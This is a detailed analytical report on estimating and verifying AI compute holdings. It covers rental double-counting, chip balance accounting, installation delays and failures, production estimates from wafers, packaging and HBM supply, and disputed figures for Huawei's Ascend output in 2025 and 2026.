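Anthropic rents nearly all of the 1.2 million or so H100e that it was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks "ownership, not usage", so its count would attribute almost none of that compute to Anthropic. A checker would have to look at the chips held by the companies Anthropic rents from. Amazon's campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by then, or 470,000 H100e. Rental complicates national figures too. The total for China in Epoch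 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so those companies could truthfully declare more compute than an accurate ownership count would show.

A tenant's spending on cloud computing provides another check on the compute it declares. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI used that figure and typical rental prices to estimate that OpenAI was using about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year. The estimate from OpenAI's declared power was 1.74 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

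The same comparison works less well for Anthropic, whose reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year, or OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

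Developers may also disagree about which rented chips they should declare. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on hardware that may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI's power figures probably exclude this hardware. Anthropic has similar arrangements with cloud companies but pays for the computing itself, so its spending figures probably include the cost.

Colossus 1 shows how large the double counting of rented chips can be. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use the whole site, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. This was believable, since Epoch AI had estimated 340 megawatts and 276,000 H100e, and the GPU counts in earlier reports added up to 230,000. But SpaceX owns these chips and counts them too. Its two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. If SpaceX declared all of them and Anthropic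 declared its roughly 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, the total would be 20% more than the sites held.

Companies could fix this by stating separately what they own, what they rent out and what they rent from others. A regulator could then compare the figures from companies renting out compute with those from the companies renting it. The declarations would need precise dates, because rentals can change quickly. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), either side can end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice. The filing also describes SpaceX training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there to Anthropic. Revenue gives some indication of how much of its fleet SpaceX rents out. A single unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, brought in about $1.52 billion of the $2.56 billion that SpaceX's AI business earned in the second quarter of 2026, according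 to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

Chips that a company has received but not switched on can make an honest declaration look too low. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 3.4 million running. If Google declared only its working chips, its declaration would be 31% lower than a count of its purchases. The estimate of running chips assumes a delay of six weeks to six months between sale and operation, and there is little direct evidence on how long installation takes. CoreWeave has described a delay of about three months, which it later cut to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers.

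A gigawatt figure for an unfinished site creates the opposite problem. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power and 1.8 million H100e, but in mid-2026 it held perhaps 1.1 million. A checker who compared the planned power with the chips delivered would find about 700,000 H100e missing and might accuse SpaceX of exaggerating. The site did not yet have enough cooling for the remaining chips. Epoch AI predicted that SpaceX would need to add about 540 megawatts of cooling capacity, and even then would need mobile coolers to support the full 1.5 gigawatts.

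When a company announces a gigawatt site, the figure may refer to the grid connection, the site's planned power use when finished, or the computers running that day. Past shipments can test only the last. A statement about the finished site is a forecast of purchases, and to refute it, critics would have to show that TSMC and the memory makers couldn't produce the chips in time.

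## The chip balance: what should exist in a country or company

A chip balance estimates how much AI compute a country or company should have in service on a given date. It starts from an earlier total, adds the chips that came in and subtracts those that left:

Expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − additions to warehouses − retirements

A checker can then compare the result with the declared figure. All quantities are in H100e, which lets the checker add different types of chip together, just as heat content lets statisticians add coal to oil in the fuel account.

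| Term | Meaning for chips | Fuel counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Capacity in service at the start of the period | None |
| Production | Finished chips from the country's packaging plants | Output of mines and wells |
| Imports | Chips that arrive, loose or inside servers | Fuel imports |
| Exports | Chips that leave, loose or inside servers | Fuel exports |
| Additions to warehouses | Growth in the number of chips in storage | Additions to stocks |
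| Retirements | Chips that broke for good or went to scrap | Burning, roughly |

The reference approach infers the amount of fuel burned from the other terms, so nobody has to measure it, but the chip balance requires a count of chips that have gone out of use. Often only the owner knows that number, which makes retirements easy to falsify.

A country's chip balance should count chips that serve foreign customers over a network, because those chips stay in the country. It therefore has no equivalent of the international bunkers line in an energy balance, which covers fuel loaded for journeys abroad.

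Chip production needs to be counted at a single stage, just as the fuel account counts crude oil but not the gasoline made from it. Packaging is the natural choice, because that is when dies and memory become a chip of known speed. A country that imports finished chips, builds them into servers and exports the servers gains no compute. But if its customs office records the chips when they arrive and not when they leave inside the servers, the balance will still include them.

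When owners take chips out of storage, the warehouse term is negative and the expected stock rises. A regulator enforcing a limit would also want a running total of stored chips, since their owners could install them later. Outsiders have only a dollar figure for vendors' unsold chips. Epoch AI converts Nvidia's and AMD's inventories into chip counts by estimating what each GPU costs to make and what share of the inventory is GPUs.

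### Errors in the opening stock

Most fuel burns within a year or so of arriving, and errors in the stock figures cancel out over time. If statisticians overestimate the coal in storage on 31 December by a million tonnes, their consumption figure will be a million tonnes too low for that year and a million too high for the next.

Errors in the balance can last for years, because chips stay in service that long and each year's expected stock becomes the next year's opening stock. If a country's opening stock was 900,000 H100e but the compilers recorded 1 million, the balance will be 100,000 too high every year until the extra chips would have reached retirement age. If customs officers miss an incoming shipment, the balance will be too low until those chips reach retirement age.

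When a chip stock grows quickly, errors in old figures have little effect on the current total. If a country's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, its stock of three years ago is only 6% of today's, so a 50% error in the old figure changes today's total by about 3%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other designers, mainly because earlier data are scarce. Leaving out the earlier chips barely changes a world total, because at 2.5-fold growth the last two years make up 84% of all sales to date.

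This shortcut is riskier for a country that can no longer buy chips freely. If its stock grows by only 20% a year, its stock three years ago equals 58% of its current total, so a 50% error in the older figure produces a 29% error in the current one. The opening stock therefore matters most in countries that export controls target.

The alternative is to find the existing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China locate old chips and track new ones. Intelligence and police agencies would combine supply records and mandatory reports with power monitoring, inspections and information from whistleblowers. That would be a large undertaking. Epoch AI tracks many of the biggest data centres individually, but in early 2026 the ones it tracks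 held less than half of the world's estimated AI compute.

### World, country and company

The terms change with the level of the account:

| Level | Added to the opening stock | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| World | Production | Additions to warehouses, retirements |
| Country | Production, imports | Exports, additions to warehouses, retirements |
| Company | Purchases, chips made for its own use | Resales, additions to warehouses, retirements |

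Imports and exports cancel out in the world total, and so does smuggling, because every chip that leaves one country enters another. The world total can therefore be fairly accurate even when nobody knows which countries a large share of the chips are in.

Anyone compiling a national account also has to decide whether to count the chips inside a country's borders or the chips its companies own. Epoch AI estimated from customs and production records that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 was in China, and separately that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Most chips that Chinese companies own are likely to be in China, so the difference in definition probably doesn't explain why one figure is about twice the other. The two estimates also rely on different records and cover different periods, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips.

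ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also tries to count China's compute in H100e. The article expresses hope that the US government already has a credible secret estimate.

For a company, purchases and resales replace trade. The vendor's immediate customer is often a server assembler, so a chip that Nvidia has already booked as sold may still be in another firm's factory. To get from the chips a company owns to those it can use, a checker has to adjust for rentals:

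Compute available = expected stock + capacity rented from others − capacity rented to others

After renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceX had about 1.1 million of its 1.4 million H100e left in mid-2026. Epoch AI also describes a deal to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to 280,000 H100e, from October 2026. Without new chips, SpaceX would then have about 840,000 H100e for its own models, or less if Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is large.

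A chip balance is also a less independent check when it relies on the company's own statements, as it partly does for SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates most companies' chip purchases from their share of vendors' sales. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, it instead used the running capacity of the data centres, which it knows partly from the company's statements. Comparing that estimate with SpaceX's declared capacity would mostly compare SpaceX's statements with each other.

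### A worked country

Suppose a country makes some of its own chips, imports more, and declares that it had 1.25 million H100e in service at the end of the year. In thousands of H100e, its balance is:

| Item | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | | 1,000 |
| Production | +200 | 1,200 |
| Imports | +300 | 1,500 |
| Exports | −20 | 1,480 |
| Additions to warehouses | −50 | 1,430 |
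| Retirements | −30 | 1,400 |
| Declared compute | | 1,250 |
| Gap | | 150 |

The gap is 11% of the expected stock. Whether this exceeds ordinary error depends on how uncertain each term is. Some of it may also come from differences of definition or timing, and only what remains after removing those counts as an unexplained gap. The possible causes include:

| Possible cause | Kind | What would help to settle it |
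|---|---|---|
| Some chips are awaiting installation | Innocent | Delivery and start-up dates |
| Owners scrapped more chips than they reported | Innocent | Asset registers, disposal receipts |
| The opening stock was too high | Innocent | Older sales records, site visits |
| Customs missed chips inside exported servers | Innocent | Import records of the trading partner |
| The declaration leaves out universities or small sites | Innocent | The rules for what to declare |
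| The government runs an undeclared data centre | Suspicious | Power use, inspections |
| Someone is building a secret reserve | Suspicious | Warehouse inspections |
| Smugglers took chips abroad | Suspicious | Serial numbers found elsewhere |

Smuggling out of the country produces the same gap as a hidden data centre, but the government's declaration would be accurate.

A gap of 150,000 H100e would matter a great deal under a strict treaty. Scher and colleagues would forbid any group of chips larger than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, and the missing capacity would be enough for more than 9,000 groups of 16 H100e.

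If the country had declared 1.5 million H100e, the gap would be −100,000. A negative gap means the declaration includes more compute than the records account for. The opening stock may have been too low, or the declaration may include capacity that the country's companies rent abroad. The count may also leave out some kinds of chip. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, which Epoch AI doesn't track. Most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed, so they would add fewer H100e to Meta's total than there are chips.

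The less innocent causes of a negative gap are exaggeration, unrecorded factories and chips smuggled in. But a government that wants to hide its compute has no reason to declare smuggled chips. If it leaves them out, they appear in neither the trade records nor the declaration, so they don't affect the gap.

Whether an estimate is above or below a company's declared figure can depend entirely on which chips the figure covers. Meta forecast 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for the end of 2024. Epoch AI's middle estimates for that date are 829,000 H100e for all the Nvidia and AMD chips Meta owned, 603,000 for its Nvidia chips alone, and 562,000 for the chips it had running. The gap is therefore +229,000, +3,000 or −38,000, depending on what Meta meant. Meta's figure was a forecast rather than a declaration, and the estimates have wide ranges, but a regulator checking a declaration would face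 the same problem if it hadn't fixed the definition in advance.

### Lifetimes and failures

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts in a data centre range from three years to more than nine. In a count of Nvidia's chips from early 2025, Epoch AI assumed an average of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about 9% of chips would retire within three years and half within five.

This assumption is a midpoint between the results of two studies. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed the 18,688 Nvidia GPUs of the Titan supercomputer over six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. That works out to one failure per GPU every nine years.

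If every failure were permanent and the rate stayed constant, about 10% of chips would fail each year at the H100 rate and 29% at the Titan rate. The invented country would lose roughly 105,000 or 290,000 H100e from its opening stock, compared with the 30,000 in its balance. The gap would fall from 150,000 to 75,000 at the H100 rate and to −110,000 at the Titan rate.

Actual losses from such failures should be smaller, since a failure doesn't always destroy the chip. But 54 days is too short to show how H100s wear out, and owners also replace chips that still work. A retirement rate of 3% a year may be reasonable for a young fleet, but there isn't enough evidence to confirm it.

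Companies often sell the chips they replace. A company should subtract the chips it sells from its balance, but its country should subtract them only if they go abroad. Epoch AI based its count partly on a list of data centres, and probably counted some second-hand chips twice, once at each site. If chips change hands after three years and total capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, as it did in that count, the duplicates are at most about a twelfth of the total.

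Old chips matter less when the stock is growing quickly, even if they keep working. In Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87% of capacity at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later. Ampere capacity rose slightly over that period, but many more of the newer Hopper chips were added.

### The delay between sale and operation

Fast growth makes delays matter more. The table gives the percentage of all capacity sold to date that would be old or new at different steady growth rates:

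| Annual growth in total sold | Sold more than five years ago | Sold in the last three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 40% | 4% |
| 1.5-fold | 13% | 10% |
| 2.5-fold | 1% | 20% |

If growth is 2.5-fold a year, ignoring the retirement of chips after five years would make the estimated stock only 1% too high. Ignoring a three-month installation delay would overstate the number of chips in service by a quarter, because only 80 of every 100 sold would be installed. If growth slowed to 20% a year, chip lifetimes would become the larger source of error.

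The same delay leaves a smaller share of capacity running at a company that is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that Google's owned capacity grew 3.7-fold during 2025 and Meta's 2.8-fold. Assuming the same range of delays for both, it estimates that about 69% of Google's capacity and 74% of Meta's was running at the end of the year.

The delay could account for the whole gap in the invented country, which made or imported 500,000 H100e during the year. If deliveries were steady, 125,000 of these arrived in the last three months, and if deliveries were growing at a 2.5-fold annual rate, about 170,000 did. These chips would account for most or all of the missing 150,000, unless the balance already lists them as stored. The compilers would have to treat the opening stock the same way. If the opening million left out chips that were awaiting installation a year earlier, those chips have since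 come into service and belong in the balance.

Server assembly and installation in the data centre each account for part of the delay. A balance that starts from factory output also has to allow for manufacturing time. Epoch AI assumes 12 weeks between making the logic dies and selling the chip. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and installation adds three months, more than a third of the capacity on finished wafers would not yet be running.

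Applying one typical delay to every chip can also give the wrong answer. In an example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go into service almost immediately. With 2.5-fold annual growth, 60% of all the capacity sold would be running. A checker who assumed that every chip waited a year would estimate 40%.

Epoch AI argues that severe installation problems can't last long without reducing sales, because companies will eventually stop buying chips they can't use. They may overbuy for a while to secure future supply. The argument is weaker for governments, because a state that expects to lose access to foreign chips could keep buying them for years and leave them in storage. Steady sales would then be poor evidence that the chips were running.

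## Counting chips from factory output

The chip balance needs a figure for production, and no chip company publishes one in full. Analysts can estimate it from what the factories use up. Every leading AI chip takes logic dies cut from an advanced wafer, a place on a packaging line, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives the example of spare wafers and memory that produce no extra chips because there isn't enough packaging capacity. The scarcest input therefore sets the ceiling:

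Chips started = the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (places on the packaging line) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Finished chips = chips started × packaging yield

### From wafers to finished chips

The H100's die measures about 814 mm², and a standard wafer is a disc 300 mm across. Dividing one area by the other gives 86 dies, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. A common approximation subtracts the waste at the edge:

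Dies per wafer ≈ π × 300² ÷ (4 × die area) − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × die area)

This gives about 63 dies per wafer for the H100. Epoch AI also treats the outer 3 mm of the wafer as unusable, which would lower the result to about 60.

Ten thousand wafers with 63 dies each hold 630,000 dies. If 60% to 80% of them work, the wafers supply about 380,000 to 500,000 good dies. For a chip with a single die, that is close to the final count, since packaging for such chips rarely fails. For a chip with two dies of this size, like Nvidia's Blackwell, the number falls quickly:

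| Stage | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 10,000 × 63 | 630,000 |
| Working dies | × 70% | 441,000 |
| Chips started, with two dies each | ÷ 2 | 220,500 |
| Finished chips, if 5% fail in packaging | × 95% | 209,000 |
| Finished chips, if there are only 1.2 million memory stacks and each chip needs eight | 150,000 × 95% | 142,500 |

In the last row, counting only wafers would overestimate the factory's chip output by nearly 50%. The shortage also leaves 141,000 working dies in storage. If more memory arrives a year later, those dies can become chips without anyone processing another wafer, and a count based on that year's wafers would miss them.

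Yield is usually the hardest of these numbers to find, and a figure for one chip can badly mislead about another. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to catch one:

Yield of the new die = (yield of the known die) ^ (new area ÷ known area)

Epoch AI applies this to a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies made on the same line would work. An analyst who applied the factory's reported 70% yield to an AI chip of that size would overstate output almost sixfold.

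### Epoch AI's component estimates

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset that covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reverses the calculation in the example above. It starts with its estimates of chips sold, adds chips that the designers had made but not sold, and works out how many wafers, packaging slots and memory stacks all these chips would have used. It then compares the result with its estimates of world supply. This tests whether factories could have made the chips that the sales estimates imply, but it doesn't provide a second count of the chips.

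The method for estimating supply differs for each input. TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each generation of its manufacturing process, such as 3 nm or 5 nm. In the last quarter of 2025, 3 nm wafers brought in $8.01 billion. At an estimated $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of capacity, so the worldwide total would be about 445,000. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 would put TSMC's own output between 364,000 and 471,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Its figures were lower than Epoch AI's in all four quarters of 2025, by amounts consistent with an average price somewhat above $20,000.

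For packaging, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth between those dates. Capacity is again measured in wafers, but each of these wafers carries several finished packages. It rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. For memory, Epoch AI divides one maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, then adjusts the results to fit published annual totals of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

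To line up supply with sales, Epoch AI's methodology places the finished logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale, instead of the 12 in its FAQ, and the packaging and memory about eight weeks before. The recent results are:

| Quarter | 3 nm wafers, world | 5 nm wafers, world | HBM market | Share of CoWoS capacity used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 334,000 | 503,000 | $7.5 billion | 98% |
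| Q1 2025 | 271,000 | 491,000 | $6.5 billion | 99% |
| Q2 2025 | 335,000 | 592,000 | $7.9 billion | 83% |
| Q3 2025 | 369,000 | 686,000 | $9.5 billion | 86% |
| Q4 2025 | 445,000 | 640,000 | $11.2 billion | 84% |

Packaging was the tightest input in the winter of 2024–25 and then eased as TSMC expanded. Memory went the other way. The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% of it in the last quarter of 2025. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI divides packaging and memory as follows, with estimates from the market research firm TrendForce for comparison:

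| Designer | CoWoS | HBM by value | HBM, TrendForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 58.5% | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% | 8% |
| All four | 87% | 90% | 95% |

The same four designers used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers, including 7.4% for Nvidia. (Epoch AI gives a total of 12% elsewhere.) Most of the rest went into phones and other products, and Apple alone probably took more 3 nm-class wafers than the four combined.

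This makes wafer output a poor upper limit on the number of AI chips. If a checker knew TSMC's total output exactly but misjudged the AI share by one percentage point, the chip count would be off by a tenth. Packaging and memory give much better limits, because AI chips use nearly all of both. If every unattributed packaging wafer in 2025 had gone into hidden chips of the usual kinds, the four designers' output would have been about 15% higher than estimated. Wafer output may soon become more useful too. SemiAnalysis expects AI chips to take about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to IFP. Wafers, packaging and memory were all in short supply in 2026. Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS packaging wafers for that year, compared with the roughly 377,000 that Epoch AI estimates it used in 2025.

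The limit that memory supply sets on computing capacity depends on which chips the designers choose to make. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s, which would have 1.7 times the total computing capacity. A checker who knew the number of stacks but not the mix of chips could therefore misjudge the total H100e by a large margin.

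Factory estimates include chips that sales records miss. US export rules stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 to China in April 2025, when many were already finished. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of them, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips at manufacturing cost, matching independent reports. Nvidia also reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of the year. All these chips had used up wafers, packaging and memory, but none had appeared in sales.

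### Reading the leftover supply

Some of the HBM supply in each quarter doesn't match any of the four designers' chips. In the last quarter of 2024, this leftover was about $2.65 billion, or 36% of the market. Epoch AI links it to Chinese stockpiling. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China that December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks there within the month. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 a gigabyte, those stacks would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The leftover fell to about $940 million in the next quarter, after the controls took effect.

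The explanation is plausible, but the leftover would not have revealed the stockpile without the reports about Samsung. The leftover was at least 32% of the market in every quarter of 2024, so the percentage hardly changed when the rush began, and the increase is visible only in dollars. A leftover can also come from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, idle machines, parts held by suppliers, or errors in the model. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, because the quarterly figures depend heavily on which quarter it assigns unsold and half-finished chips to. In its simulations for 2025, the four designers' estimated use exceeded total HBM supply about 5% of the time and almost never exceeded total packaging capacity.

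Other analysts' estimates agree fairly well. Epoch AI estimates AMD's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 55,000 wafers, and JP Morgan estimates it at 52,000. Their estimates for Google differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000, possibly because JP Morgan counted everything that Broadcom ordered, including chips for other customers. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because analysts read each other's work and often rely on the same industry contacts.

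They need those contacts because the companies publish so little:

| Company | What it publishes | What it keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Wafer revenue by process generation, remarks on shortages | Wafers and packaging for each customer, prices, yields, packaging capacity |
| SK Hynix | Memory revenue, sometimes the percentage from HBM | HBM stacks for each customer, yields |
| Micron | Occasional figures for HBM revenue | HBM stacks for each customer, yields |
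| Nvidia | The value of parts, half-finished goods and finished goods | How many chips of each model these contain |

A government could ask manufacturers for more information. IFP drafted questions for the US Commerce Department to ask TSMC and the memory makers before it licenses chip exports to China. The questions include how full the relevant production lines are and what share of customers' demand the suppliers can meet. The answers would show which input was scarce. To count chips, the department would also need the number of wafers made for each customer and the yield at every stage, which are among the industry's most closely guarded figures.

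### Huawei's output in 2025

For China, even the published half of this evidence is mostly missing. Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make just 200,000 that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put shipments at 805,000 for 2025 and 507,000 for 2024 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, and called the 200,000 figure significantly off the mark. Other reports fell in between. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

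Part of the disagreement may come from counting different things. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", which could mean what Chinese factories were able to make from scratch. SemiAnalysis counted every chip shipped, including those built around foreign dies.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has the figures needed to test the first reading. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was processing about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm line in early 2025. The Ascend die measures 666 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer, and CSIS's source said that only 20%, or 16, were fully functional. A 910C needs two, and about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. The wafers required would be:

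| 910Cs made in a year | Working dies needed | Wafers a month | Share of SMIC's 7 nm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 533,000 | 2,800 | 14% |
| 400,000 | 1,067,000 | 5,600 | 28% |
| 800,000 | 2,133,000 | 11,100 | 56% |

None of these is impossible. SMIC also makes phone chips on this line, and Patel and colleagues say it gave a fairly small part of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone chips made better business sense. So 200,000 is quite a reasonable figure for chips made entirely in China. But it depends on how SMIC divides its wafers between the two, which SMIC doesn't publish, and on a yield from a single unnamed source. Doubling the yield would double the output with no change visible to outsiders.

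By the same arithmetic, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million Ascend dies, including defective ones, so the SemiAnalysis report is wrong to say that 20,000 wafers a month produce "millions" of dies per month. At CSIS's yield, that many wafers a month would supply about 3.8 million working dies a year.

Huawei got Ascend dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. It ordered the TSMC dies through shell companies before the United States closed the loophole. Officials told CSIS that Huawei received more than two million of them, and Patel and colleagues say more than 2.9 million. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a teardown of the 910C in which the analysis firm TechInsights found logic made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix.

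These dies could account for nearly all the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate. Of its 805,000 chips for 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two dies each. Most of its 507,000 chips for 2024 were 910Bs, which have one. If a quarter of all packages failed, the two years' output would have required 2.6 to 3 million dies. Huawei could therefore have shipped 800,000 chips in 2025 even if SMIC had made very few usable dies, which makes the low and high estimates easier to reconcile than they first appear. Huawei probably did use a fair number of SMIC dies, since Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last up to nine more months, and a teardown examines only a handful of chips.

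*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses 400,000 chips as its middle case for 2025 and calls 800,000 double the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire gives SemiAnalysis's figure as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The closest match in the SemiAnalysis report is a forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, based on Chinese-made memory alone, so McGuire may have mistaken the 2026 forecast for the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025.

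### The memory stockpile

Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by the time the controls took effect at the end of 2024, by SemiAnalysis's count. A 910C needs eight, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million of them if no package failed. Epoch AI worked out how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
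| Used in 300,000 910Bs (four each) and 610,000 910Cs (eight each), with 20% lost in packaging | −7.6 million |
| Left over | 2.8 million |

The remainder would be enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and, at an 80% packaging yield, to finish 280,000 of them. Huawei doesn't publish its packaging yield. If it were 75%, as CSIS's sources said, the remainder would be enough to finish only about 215,000, almost a quarter fewer.

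Because Huawei can stockpile memory, a lower estimate of its chip output in 2025 implies a higher possible output in 2026, unless the memory went somewhere else. If Huawei had made only 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 instead of 610,000, it would have kept enough memory to make 690,000 in 2026 instead of 280,000. The total over both years is the same, so the stockpile is better evidence of how many chips Huawei could make in all than of when it made them.

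### Huawei's output in 2026

Patel and colleagues expected production to fall once the foreign memory ran out. They thought CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. US officials weighing chip exports in late 2025 reportedly had an estimate of "a few million" 910Cs for the same year. Epoch AI's median for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types, which matches the shipments that Huawei itself expected, according to the *Wall Street Journal*:

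| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 910C figure is higher than 280,000 because Epoch AI assumes that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

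Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. Most of the other chips use a different kind of memory, so the HBM shortage doesn't limit them. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads a prompt, which depends less on memory speed, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. A checker who assumed that HBM limited Huawei's output in 2026 would miss half of the chips. Epoch AI infers the type of memory partly from the chip's specifications and a purported photograph, so that isn't certain either.

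The new chips are also easier to make. Each contains two dies of about 400 mm², down from about 665 mm² in the 910C. If 20% of the larger dies worked, the yield formula gives about 38% for the smaller ones. A wafer fits 143 of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get about 54 working dies per wafer instead of 16. An analyst who kept using 16 would underestimate the number of chips by a factor of more than three, though each new die has less silicon for computing.

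Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide about 880,000 H100e of computing capacity, compared with 23 million H100e for the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. If the Huawei estimate were off by a factor of two, the world total would hardly change, but a check on China's declared production would be off by the full factor of two.

Delays in Chinese factories add to the error. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. With output nearly doubling in a year, a checker who applied TSMC's schedule to SMIC's wafers would overstate the number of finished chips by about 30%. Timing assumptions affect memory forecasts even more. Epoch AI treats the published figures for CXMT's capacity as year-end levels and allows five months from wafer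 to finished chip, which together cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Even an exact count of SMIC's wafers wouldn't show what share went to Huawei. Cambricon, a rival Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and needs the same production lines. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that the combined output of these factories could exceed SMIC's in 2026.

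## Counting chips from vendor revenue

Analysts can also start from what chip companies earn, which listed companies have to report every quarter. The number sold of each model is then:

Chips sold = AI chip revenue × share of it from that model ÷ average selling price

The average selling price is the vendor's revenue from a chip type divided by the number sold. Vendors rarely publish it, so analysts estimate it from press reports, production costs and occasional remarks by executives.

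Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Of that, $8.2 billion came from networking, the cables and switches that connect chips, so dividing the whole $51.2 billion by a chip price would overstate the chip count by 19%. The remaining $43.0 billion, which Nvidia calls compute, includes a little software and cloud revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its chip sales estimates, puts the software and cloud share at 1% to 5%. Removing 3%, the midpoint, leaves about $41.7 billion.

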